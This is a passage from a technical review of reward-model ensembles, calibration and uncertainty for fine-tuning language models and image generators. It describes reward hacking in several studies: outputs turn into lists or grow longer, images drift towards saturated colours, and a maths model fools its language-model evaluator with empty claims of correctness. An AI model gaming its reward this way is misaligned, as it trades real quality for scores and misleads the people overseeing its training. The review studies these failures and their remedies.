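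As PPO training of the language model raised the proxy reward, the score from the larger T5 often fell. This happened most with single reward models, in many cases with finetune ensembles, and with pretrain ensembles only at the smallest size. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the larger T5, which suggests that a judge trained on the same labels as the members scores outputs too highly.

In these experiments the plain mean did about as well as the more cautious rules, and the minimum was generally worse. Taking a minimum also raises a technical problem: the members' arbitrary offsets for a prompt cancel when the mean ranks several answers, but not when the minimum does. If one member's offset is far below the others, its score is always the lowest, and the ensemble behaves like that one model. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during reward-model training,

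$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers to prompt $x$. It pulls the scores of each pair towards a common centre of zero.

### Errors that every member shares

Some kinds of reward hacking persisted even with pretrain ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues found five such kinds by inspecting the outputs of language models trained against mid-sized reward models. They then compared the ensemble's mean with its five members.

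- On the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half for the ensemble and for three of its members. In the preference data it was about 8 per cent, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. The longest passage they had in common with the source post, by a measure that allows gaps, doubled too.
- Summaries trained for agreement with their source became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict its source.

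The preference data slightly favored longer summaries and copying, and training amplified both tendencies far beyond anything in the data. The lists are stranger, because preferred answers contained them no more often than rejected ones.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to how ensembles extrapolate. Members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, where small differences in training can change which side an answer falls on. Optimisation can push outputs far from that boundary and from the training data, into a region where all the members follow the same trend. Their scores then agree, so neither averaging them nor penalising disagreement stops the language model from moving further in that direction.

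### Different architectures and datasets

One arXiv search found no study that trains image reward models differing only in random seed and then fine-tunes a generator against them. The search did not cover resampled data or video. It therefore remains an open question whether Eisenstein and colleagues' ranking of the two kinds of seed holds for images.

Image researchers more often combine reward models that other groups have released. These models can still share a pretrained network. PickScore and HPSv2, the second version of HPS, learned from different raters and images, but Clark and colleagues note that both are fine-tuned from OpenCLIP-H, an openly released version of CLIP. The pair therefore resembles a finetune ensemble whose members were trained on different data, and both may miss whatever OpenCLIP-H misses. ImageReward is built on BLIP, so including it adds a different pretrained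 network.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, combined ImageReward with PickScore. They tested the combination on 27,500 images for 550 prompts, with three people judging whether each image matched its prompt. PickScore can correct some of ImageReward's errors, but not those it shares. For a prompt asking for an apple and a deer, ImageReward gives the wrong image 1.453 and the right one 0.800, while PickScore ranks them correctly. For a prompt asking for a book and a teddy bear, ImageReward, PickScore, CLIP and BLIP-2 all give the wrong image the higher score, so no average of the four could rank this pair correctly.

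Before averaging, Kim and colleagues compare each score with the scores of the same image for similar but wrong prompts, a step they call TextNorm:

$$r^X(x_0,y) = \frac{\exp(r(x_0,y)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=0}^{m}\exp(r(x_j,y)/\tau)}$$

Here $y$ is the image, $x_0$ its prompt, $x_1,\dots,x_m$ the wrong prompts and $\tau$ a temperature. For "a photo of two dogs", a wrong prompt might ask for three dogs. The result always lies between 0 and 1, which puts both models on a common scale.

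Unlike averaging, the formula also cancels any bonus that both models give an image regardless of the prompt. If both add half a point to any saturated image, for example, the bonus multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor. The formula also cancels the reward for real beauty that has nothing to do with the prompt, which suits a score meant only to measure how well the image matches the prompt.

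Kim and colleagues measured how often an image that matched the prompt scored higher than one that did not. The rate was 0.764 for PickScore alone, 0.780 after TextNorm and 0.822 with ImageReward added. The last gain cannot be credited to averaging alone, because they did not report ImageReward with TextNorm separately, and they used the mean for some prompts and a variance penalty for others. After fine-tuning, people judging how well images matched the prompt gave the method twice as many wins as the baseline reward models, but this result also reflects all parts of the method together.

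*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) reports a text experiment in which a wider choice of models did not prevent reward hacking. Rentschler and Roberts trained the language model Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K school mathematics problems without showing it the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator, also a language model, would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the trained model was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent. After much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become full of empty assurances that the answer was correct, and the evaluator gave these solutions a high probability of "Yes".

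Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators from different model families: the trained model itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as before. They do not state in the text how far it fell. The trained model had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded even though the solutions were wrong.

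This happened under a rule that gives a single low score considerable weight. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and the fourth at 0.01, averaging the logarithms gives a probability of about 0.31, compared with about 0.75 for an ordinary average. However, one of the four evaluators changed along with the trained model, and the training loss had no KL penalty to limit how far that model could move. The evaluators were also general language models answering a question and had not been trained on human preferences, so the result may not carry over fully to image reward models.

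Adding correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer into the evaluator's prompt for 10 per cent of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and doing so for even 1 per cent greatly reduced the collapse. This agrees with Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, since the correct answers come from outside the evaluators.

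### Variants of a single reward model

Training and running several large reward models takes a lot of compute, so some methods instead give a single network several output layers, or "heads". *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares a language reward model with three heads against a single-head model and an ensemble of three full models. It uses the gold-reward design, with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. With the single-head model, the gold score rose and then fell during PPO, a familiar failure that the three-head model reduced. But the heads all receive the same internal representation of an answer, so they cannot detect a defect in the answer that the representation does not capture.

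Dropout is another substitute that takes little compute, because it makes a different random variant of the reward model at every training step. Clark and colleagues applied it to the LAION Aesthetic predictor to prevent a collapse in image variety, but it didn't work. Because their aim was to preserve variety, the failure is not direct evidence about errors in the reward. They also tried rewarding differences between the images in a batch, which increased variety when weighted heavily but lowered the aesthetic score.

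Clark and colleagues had more success reducing overfitting to the reward with a method that needs no second reward model. They kept the generator's original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights. After training, they multiplied the added weights by a constant below 1, which moves the generator part of the way back to its starting point. In a test with HPSv2 as the training reward and PickScore as the held-out metric, this worked better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty. Both scores come from models based on OpenCLIP-H, so the test may miss errors that they share.

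Scoring an image at several noise levels and averaging the results is another way to get many scores from one model. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, perturb the finished image and the generator instead. Their method, RSA-FT, treats reward hacking as a relative of adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image drastically alter a classifier's verdict. It replaces the reward of an image $x$ with the lowest reward of any image within a small distance $\rho$ (here a distance, no longer a correlation). Finding the exact minimum would be slow, so Kim and Sim take one step in the direction that lowers the reward fastest:

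$$\tilde r(x) \approx r\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)$$

The method also perturbs the generator's weights. At each training step, it finds the small change in the weights that would lower the reward most, generates an image with the changed weights, perturbs that image and computes the gradient at that point. It then uses the gradient to update the original weights. This resembles taking the lowest score from an ensemble whose members are the same reward model applied to slightly different images.

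Kim and Sim first checked whether steep rewards go together with poor images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured how far a small perturbation lowered the reward. The size of this drop correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations were measured over the course of fine-tuning, so they may only reflect that the drop and the scores both change as training goes on.

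They then added RSA-FT to four methods that backpropagate through the reward model. The table gives their results for two of these methods on the HPSv2 test prompts, with HPS values multiplied by 100.

| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
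| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

With AlignProp alone, PickScore fell below its starting value although HPS rose, which is a sign of reward hacking. RSA-FT reversed the fall but also raised HPS by seven points, so part of the benefit may come from better optimisation in general. The gains with ReFL are much smaller. On the newer generator Stable Diffusion 3, HPS rose by only 0.21 to 0.55 points. The paper prints larger gains beside those scores, but they match the table for Stable Diffusion XL and appear to be a copying error.

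In a study with 17 raters, people preferred images from RSA-FT to those from the same method without it in 57 to 65 per cent of comparisons for appearance and 57 to 68 per cent for match with the prompt. Kim and Sim consider the study too small for firm conclusions.

How much an exploitable error shrinks under such smoothing depends on its width. Suppose a reward model adds a bonus $h$ to one exact pattern of pixels, and the bonus falls off around it as a bell curve of width $w$. After taking the minimum within distance $\rho$, the bonus at the centre is

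$$h\,e^{-\rho^2/(2w^2)}$$

About 1 per cent of the bonus remains if the width is a third of $\rho$, and 99.5 per cent if it is ten times $\rho$. Smoothing therefore removes rewards that depend on a precise arrangement of pixels, which backpropagation is especially good at finding.

A bonus for saturated colours is broad in this sense. The best value of $\rho$ in Kim and Sim's search was 0.01, and a change of that length spread over a whole image is invisible. Any perturbed image is therefore almost as saturated as the original and receives almost the same bonus. If the reward rises steadily with saturation, the perturbation lowers the scores of saturated and muted images by the same amount, and training still moves the generator towards saturated images. Perturbing the generator's weights does not help either, because the same reward model scores the result.

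## Whether an ensemble judges better than one model

When every member of an ensemble shares a broad error, correcting it usually requires a reward signal with more capacity, meaning higher accuracy on human labels. More capacity requires more parameters, memory and scoring passes, and a developer can use the same resources for several small members or one larger model.

Each member of an ensemble needs its own copy of the weights and its own pass over every input, so memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of members, as *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) explains. Five reward models with 2 billion parameters each take about as much memory as one with 10 billion, and roughly as much computation per image, so the natural comparison is with the 10-billion-parameter model. The text experiments of Coste and colleagues and of Eisenstein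 and colleagues mainly compared ensembles with single models the size of one member, which need a fifth as much memory and computation.

### What averaging adds to small models

Suppose a small reward model shrinks every image until a sixth finger is no longer visible. Five copies trained with different seeds will score many images differently, and averaging removes part of that variance, but none of the five can penalize the sixth finger. A larger model that processes the image at full resolution can, so it has less bias. Training the ensemble's members differently can also lower bias. If one of the five works at full resolution and scores a six-fingered hand one point lower than the others do, the mean falls by 0.2 points.

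An average of nonlinear models can represent judgements that no single member can. Suppose two reward models can each apply only one threshold to an image's colour saturation, measured from 0 to 1. One gives a point to images above 0.3, and the other gives a point to images below 0.7. Their mean is 1 between the thresholds and 0.5 outside them, so it favours moderate saturation, which neither model can do alone. Averaging linear models that use the same features does not add this ability, because the result is another linear model.

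This works only if the members learn different thresholds. If every training run produces the same threshold, the average is the same function as each member. The extra expressive power comes from differences between training runs, so it counts as a reduction in variance, though it looks like a gain in capacity.

### Deep ensembles and larger networks

The closest comparisons between an ensemble and a single larger network come from image classification. A deep ensemble there averages the predicted probabilities of several networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet18 classifiers with a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4. The two performed equally well. Both had a Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and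 the correct answer) of about 0.084 on the standard CIFAR10 test images and about 0.210 on CIFAR10.1, a newer, harder test set.

Abe and colleagues then measured, image by image, how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single ResNet18. The gains had a correlation of 0.81 on the standard test images and 0.76 on the newer ones. That is about as high as they would expect between two equally good ensembles, so the two mostly corrected the same mistakes.

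As with reward scores, averaging the members' predictions removes an amount of error equal to their disagreement. For the Brier score this holds on every image, so an ensemble gains most on the images its members disagree about. Given the correlation, a bigger network would also improve on most of these images.

A single network's accuracy on familiar test images closely predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and the ensembles followed the same trend, with no extra robustness. So did ensembles that mixed four networks of similar accuracy, often with different architectures. This is discouraging for mixed ensembles of reward models, but not conclusive. The classifiers learned from the same benchmark data, whereas PickScore and ImageReward also differ in their human labels. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, since it is not always straightforward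 to train a single larger one to perform as well.

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, later worked out when a majority vote pays off. Let $E$ be the members' average error rate, $D$ the rate at which two randomly drawn members give different answers, and $I$ the share of the average member's errors that the vote removes. For a choice between two answers, such as which of two images people prefer, their bounds are

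$$\frac{D}{E} - 1 \;\le\; I \;\le\; \frac{D}{E}$$

The proof assumes, roughly, that narrow majorities are right at least as often as they are wrong. If the members misjudge 30 per cent of pairs but disagree on only 6 per cent, majority voting can remove at most a fifth of the errors. High disagreement therefore does not guarantee that voting helps if the error rate is even higher.

In one set of experiments, ensembling helped less when each network was large enough to fit its training data perfectly. Ensembling may help some image reward models more, because developers train them for only one pass through the labels, so the models probably still misjudge many training pairs.

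### One larger reward model

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested the single-model route for image and video generation, with reward models of 1 to 26 billion parameters built on the vision-language model InternVL. The reward model receives the prompt, a list of criteria, a new image and a reference image, and answers whether the new image is better. The score is the probability it gives to "yes". The reference is a strong image, picked from several that the generator made before fine-tuning.

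Wu and colleagues used ReFL to fine-tune two image generators, FLUX.1-dev and Seedream 3.0, against each reward model. Human evaluators then checked whether the images showed what 240 prompts described. The last two columns give the resulting scores out of 100.

| Parameters of the reward model | Accuracy on held-out training data | Accuracy on other datasets | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
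| No reward model | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.70% | 69.10% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.36% | 69.59% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.37% | 71.92% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.92% | 71.94% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.44% | 80.90% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

The largest model did best on every measure, but the 4-billion-parameter model was less accurate on held-out training data than the 2-billion-parameter model. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on other datasets better predicts how well a reward model trains a generator. Yet that accuracy barely changed between 4 and 8 billion parameters, while Seedream's score rose by 2.1 points. The benefit of a larger reward model also depends on the generator. Going from 1 to 26 billion parameters added 9.9 points for Seedream and only 2.9 for FLUX.

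Evaluators compared the fine-tuned text-to-video generator with its starting version. The fine-tuned generator's win rate minus its loss rate rose from 28 per cent with the smallest reward model to 49 per cent with the largest.

A single model can also improve without more parameters. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on reasons for its verdicts, written by a stronger model, raised Seedream's score from 81.6 to 83.6, more than half the gain from moving to 26 billion parameters.

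Wu and colleagues also claim that large reward models resist reward hacking. Their evidence is that the variance of the reward stayed high late in training with the 26-billion-parameter model but shrank early with the two smallest models. They interpret low variance as a sign that the generator has collapsed onto uniform, high-scoring images.

This is weak evidence about hacking, because the variance also shrinks when the probability of "yes" approaches its ceiling of 1, and it can stay high while the generator exploits an error on some prompts and not on others. The human scores are more persuasive because they show that the images did improve. But they measure only how well the images match the prompt, so the images could become less realistic or less beautiful without scoring lower.

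In a passing remark, He and colleagues object that a larger reward model is still vulnerable to images unlike its training data. The accuracies above are consistent with this, since even the largest model misjudged 19 per cent of the pairs from other datasets. Those pairs came from public preference benchmarks, and a generator fine-tuned against the model may produce much stranger images. The objection applies equally to ensembles, because Eisenstein and colleagues saw reward hacking persist even when the members were pretrained separately.

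### One image at several noise levels

A single reward model can also evaluate the same image more than once. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiNa-LRM, a reward model built on the 2-billion-parameter image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A generator's network already processes images at every noise level, and different levels may reveal different features. DiNa-LRM scores images as latents, the compressed form such generators use, so it doesn't have to decode them into pixels first.

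In training, the method adds the same noise to both images of a preference pair, at a random level $t$ between 0 and 1. With the constants that Liu and colleagues chose, the predicted probability that people prefer the first image is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{2\,(2t^2+0.01)}}\right)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score difference of 0.5 means a probability above 99.9 per cent for clean images, but only about 73 per cent at $t=0.4$. The formula thus allows for the details that noise has hidden.

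DiNa-LRM can score a finished image by adding noise at levels 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running the network once at each level. It joins the features from the three passes into one sequence, from which a small scoring network produces a single score. Unlike a fixed average of three scores, this scoring network can weight the noise levels differently for different images.

Combining three noise levels raised mean accuracy over four preference datasets from 71.49 per cent, with one pass at $t=0.4$, to 72.48 per cent. The largest gain was on HPDv2, from 82.13 to 84.31 per cent. On HPDv3, the source of the training data, accuracy fell by 0.18 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues trained the model with the same uncertainty at all noise levels, combining three levels lowered mean accuracy from 70.68 to 70.41 per cent.

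The gain probably comes from information that differs between noise levels, because there was little random error to average out. Liu and colleagues scored 1,000 pairs ten times each at $t=0.4$, with fresh noise each time. On average, only 2.3 per cent of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict.

Scoring at three levels takes three passes through the generator's network and a longer input for the scoring network. Liu and colleagues do not report measurements of the extra computation or memory this requires. They report that their method's peak memory is 51.4 per cent lower than that of the vision-language reward model HPSv3, but this figure is for scoring at one level. They also tested versions that use more of the generator's layers, which allows a rough comparison.

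| Layers used | Noise levels | Layer passes per image | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 71.49% |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 71.85% |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 72.76% |
| 12 | 3 | 36 | 72.48% |

The 20-layer version was 0.28 points more accurate than the three-level combination and used little more than half as many layer passes, although it keeps more weights in memory. The difference is too small to rank the two with confidence, but it gives no reason to run the extra passes.

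The underlying generator's parameter count predicted capacity poorly here. The same method reached only 69.87 per cent with the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev. Liu and colleagues used only the first 19 layers of that generator, and suspect that larger generators spread the useful features over more layers. HPSv3, built on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, reached 74.84 per cent.

During long GRPO training against DiNa-LRM, the generator began adding people the prompt had not mentioned and drifted towards an anime style. Combining the reward model's scores from several noise levels would probably not prevent this, because every score comes from the same network, trained on the same labels.

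### Averaging weights instead of scores

Weight averaging aims to get the benefit of an ensemble from a single model. Ramé and colleagues proposed it for reward models in *WARM* (2024). A developer fine-tunes several reward models and averages their corresponding weights to form one network. Scoring then takes one pass and one set of weights, though training still takes one run per member.

The result approximates an average of scores if the members' weights lie close together. With $M$ members, write the weights of member $m$ as $\bar\theta + \delta_m$, where $\bar\theta$ is the average, so that the deviations $\delta_m$ sum to zero. Expanding the score $r$ around $\bar\theta$ gives

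$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m r(\bar\theta+\delta_m) \approx r(\bar\theta) + \frac{1}{2M}\sum_m \delta_m^\top H\,\delta_m$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the weights. The first-order terms cancel, so the two averages differ only by a term that shrinks with the square of the deviations.

The approximation can fail completely when the networks' weights are far apart. Suppose two networks each have one internal unit that measures sharpness and one that measures blur, and both score an image as sharpness minus blur. In the first network, unit 1 measures sharpness and unit 2 measures blur. In the second, the order is reversed. The networks give identical scores, but the output weights are +1 and −1 in the first and −1 and +1 in the second. Averaging them gives output weights of zero, so the combined network scores every image zero.

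Developers normally average the weights of models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, and these models share that network's errors. PickScore and HPSv2 both start from OpenCLIP-H, so averaging their weights is conceivable. ImageReward can't be included in that average because it has a different architecture. A weight-averaged model gives only one score per image, so a developer who wants to measure disagreement has to keep the separate models.

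### Combined scorers at inference time

Ensembles can also select finished images without any fine-tuning. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a "verifier ensemble" that ranks the candidates for each prompt by LAION Aesthetic, CLIPScore and ImageReward, then picks the image with the best average rank. Because the three scorers measure partly different things, this is closer to a multi-reward sum than to a same-target ensemble. Ranking puts the scores on a common scale but discards the size of the gaps, so an image that comes second by a small margin loses as much as one that comes second by a large margin.

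Ma and colleagues applied this to FLUX.1-dev on the 200 prompts of DrawBench, with a search budget equal to 96 candidates per prompt. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the selected images from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including accuracy, originality and visual quality.

| Selected by | LAION Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
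| LAION Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting by beauty alone made the images match their prompts slightly less well, and selecting by CLIPScore alone made them less beautiful. Selecting by the average rank improved all three scores and earned the highest grade, about one point above selecting by ImageReward.

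On T2I-CompBench, which tests whether images have the right colours, shapes, numbers and arrangements, ImageReward alone beat the combination in all six categories, scoring 0.627 to 0.596 on shape, for example. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the aesthetic score, which doesn't take the prompt into account. Adding a scorer therefore improved results on tests of what that scorer measures and worsened them on other tests.

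Their budget counts passes through the generator but not the compute used for scoring. This omission matters little when small scorers judge images from a large generator that takes 30 steps, but a great deal when the generator is fast and the scorer is large. Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, studied generators that make an image in one step. They replaced a multimodal language model, which judges finished images, with a verifier that reads the generator's internal features. This cut the combined time for generation and scoring by 63.3 per cent. When both methods were given the same time, the verifier improved results on GenEval, a test of prompt accuracy, by 2.7 per cent.

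Each extra scorer in an ensemble takes time that could be used to generate more candidates. If scoring an image takes half as long as generating it, the time needed to generate 96 images without scoring them is enough to generate and score 64 with one scorer, but only 38 with three.

### Comparisons at equal compute

None of these experiments compares a same-target ensemble of image reward models with one larger reward model at equal compute. Abe and colleagues matched their classifiers by performance. They cite earlier work in which a single large network did about as well as an ensemble with a similar number of parameters, but they also cite Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020), who describe cases in which ensembling smaller models is more efficient. For image rewards, the DiNa-LRM results come closest to the missing comparison and slightly favour the deeper single model, though Liu and colleagues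 did not design their experiments to test this.

Thirteen of the 2-billion-parameter models tested in RewardDance would together have as many parameters as the largest one. To match the largest model's accuracy on other datasets, a majority vote of the thirteen would have to make 37 per cent fewer errors than a single 2-billion-parameter model. Theisen and colleagues' upper bound allows this only if two randomly drawn members disagree on at least 11 per cent of the pairs. Their lower bound guarantees it only if the members disagree on about 42 per cent, which is roughly how often they would disagree if their errors were fully independent. Members fine-tuned from the same pretrained network are unlikely to disagree that often, but they could well disagree on more than 11 per cent, so the bounds do not settle whether the ensemble or the largest model would judge better.

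## Whether disagreement is a calibrated measure of uncertainty

When the members of an ensemble score an image very differently, there is reason to trust their average less only if disagreement carries information about error. Discussions of this question often conflate three claims, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Predicted preference probabilities match frequencies | Group pairs by predicted probability and compare it with how often people preferred the image |
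| Disagreement is larger where error is larger | Compare the spread of the members' scores with the size of the error, on outputs whose quality is known |
| Disagreement rises on unfamiliar outputs | Compare the spread on outputs like the training data with the spread on outputs unlike it |

Each of these claims can hold without the others. Five identical copies of a well-calibrated reward model give probabilities that match observed frequencies, but they never disagree, even on the pairs they rank wrongly. Ensemble members may also disagree more about watercolours than about photographs because they trained on few watercolours, even though their average still ranks watercolours correctly. Disagreement can reveal reward hacking only if it tracks error on the images a generator makes late in fine-tuning, which tests on ordinary images cannot establish.

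### Probabilities and frequencies

A reliability curve plots how often people preferred an image against the probability that the reward model gave it. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,|f_m - p_m|$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $n_m$ the number in group $m$, $p_m$ the average predicted probability in that group and $f_m$ the observed frequency. If half the predictions are 0.6 and correct 60 per cent of the time, and the other half are 0.9 but correct 80 per cent of the time, the ECE is 0.05. A low ECE does not make a reward model useful, because a model that gives every image a 50 per cent chance has an ECE of zero if the images in each pair are in random order.

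Text reward models are fairly well calibrated. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found that the averaged predictions of its ensembles were well calibrated, and that calibration improved with larger models and more data. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of adding uncertainty to a text reward model and reports an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 for all of them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sorts answers into three tiers of quality, and its training lowered the ECE of a 32-billion-parameter model from 0.267 to 0.052.

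Developers can also correct the probabilities after training. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which predicts rewards from camera images of robot tasks, divides every score difference by one fitted constant, a step called temperature scaling. This gave an ECE of 0.043, and fitting a more flexible rising curve lowered it to 0.001. But dividing by a positive constant never changes which of two images scores higher, so a reward model that wrongly scores saturated images higher still does so after temperature scaling, and best-of-n still picks the same image.

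Calibration on one set of outputs may not carry over to another. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examines process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly written solution will end in a correct answer. Before correction, these models consistently overestimated that chance, especially when a weaker language model wrote the solutions or the problems were harder.

Fine-tuning a generator can break calibration in a similar way. Suppose a reward model gives each image in a group a 90 per cent chance of matching its prompt. Of every 100 such images from the original generator, 90 match and 10 have a flaw that the reward model misses. If fine-tuning makes the flawed images as common as the good ones, only half will match, but the unchanged reward model will still give each one a 90 per cent chance.

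### Disagreement and error in a text ensemble

Gleave and Irving also tested whether disagreement tracks error. They built each member from the same pretrained language model, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher, by replacing its last layer with a randomly initialized one and fine-tuning the whole network on human comparisons of summaries. Each member trained on a different random half of the comparisons, each counted twice. The models had between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

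Their first test was active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. If disagreement reveals what an ensemble has not yet learned, labels for the most disputed pairs should teach it more than labels for random pairs. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons of Reddit summaries and asked for the label of the one it judged most informative, up to 4,096 labels in all. Gleave and Irving tried three rules for choosing:

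- the pair whose predicted probability was closest to 50 per cent
- the pair on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most
- the pair with the highest predicted reward according to one randomly chosen member

Over five training runs, none of these rules gave significantly better accuracy than choosing at random.

The rules or the data could have been at fault, so the second test measured the error directly. Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities and measured the error on each pair as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the true probability. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Training members on different samples of the data made no significant difference.

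As in the gold-reward design, any error that the members share with the reference model counts as correct, so the correlation could be lower if people judged the errors.

Adding members probably helps partly because it makes the estimate of the spread more precise. If scores are normally distributed, a variance estimated from $J$ members has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(J-1)}$, which is 100 per cent with three members, 71 per cent with five and 22 per cent with 42. An ensemble of the usual size therefore gives only a rough estimate of disagreement on any single output.

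Even a perfect estimate would not produce a very high correlation. Suppose an ensemble knew the typical size $s$ of its error on every pair. The actual error is still a random draw, $e = sz$, where $z$ has a standard normal distribution, so

$$\log|e| = \log s + \log|z|$$

The last term has a variance of $\pi^2/8$, about 1.23. If $\log s$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, meaning that most values of the typical error size $s$ lie within a factor of 1.6 of the median, the correlation between the two logarithms is $0.5/\sqrt{0.25+1.23}$, or 0.41. A correlation of 0.36 is therefore not as bad as it looks. Averaging the errors over many pairs with similar disagreement would remove this noise and give a clearer test, but the noise would still affect a decision about one image.

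Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained network. They suggest pretraining several networks instead, but did not test this. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models with different pretraining disagree more, which fits the explanation, but they did not measure whether the extra disagreement correlates with error.

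### Variation between models trained on the same data

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much ten text reward models differ after training on the same data with the same settings. They trained one reward model, based on the language model Gemma-2B, on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze the network, added nine more output heads and trained all ten heads on the same pairs.

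The variance of the ten scores for each preferred answer averaged above 4 in all four test sets, which covered chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about two points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-point lead gives an answer an 88 per cent chance of being preferred, so differences of this size can matter.

Some of this variation could come from harmless offsets, which cancel when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also measured the variance of the difference in score between the preferred and rejected answers. This was substantial too, so the ten heads had learned different preferences.

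Banerjee and colleagues attribute the variation to limited data and randomness in training. Part of it may also be left over from the heads' random starting weights, because the heads trained for only half a pass through the data. Each head is a linear function of the same frozen features, so the Bradley–Terry training loss has no separate local minima. If the data determine a single best head, all ten would reach it with enough training. The variance measurements do not show whether answers with more disagreement also had larger errors.

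*RewardUQ* tests uncertainty estimates more broadly. It compares ensembles of small output heads, ensembles of small sets of added weights, dropout, and a Bayesian method that estimates uncertainty for one linear head. Its ensembles use Eisenstein and colleagues' centring penalty to keep offsets from inflating the spread.

From each uncertainty estimate, the study derives an upper and a lower bound on the preference probability. It counts an error when the observed frequency in a group of pairs lies beyond the average bound. This error was below 0.01 for all four methods. Because bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair would give zero error, the study also uses a measure that rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises it in wrong ones. No method did best throughout by this measure. Methods that keep the starting network frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward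 model.

### Unfamiliar outputs

The text experiments give mixed evidence on whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar outputs. Coste and colleagues saw the variance among ensemble members grow about 2.5-fold as a language model trained against their plain mean. Eisenstein and colleagues found kinds of reward hacking in which the members still agreed on outputs far from the training data. Rising disagreement can therefore be a useful warning, but its absence does not show that the scores are still reliable.

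A reward model can be as accurate on unfamiliar outputs as on familiar ones. Gleave and Irving trained their reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and also tested them on summaries of news articles. The largest model agreed with human labels on 64.8 per cent of the Reddit pairs and 65.9 per cent of the news pairs. An uncertainty measure that rose only because the articles were unfamiliar would have wrongly indicated a higher error rate.

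### TextNorm

In an early study on images, Kim and colleagues use TextNorm to compare a reward model's score for the right prompt with its scores for similar but wrong prompts. They treat this comparison as a measure of confidence, so the closer the scores, the less certain they consider the reward model and the lower the reward. For simple prompts, a rule can create the wrong versions by changing the number of objects. For more complex prompts, a language model writes them, guided by examples of common failures.

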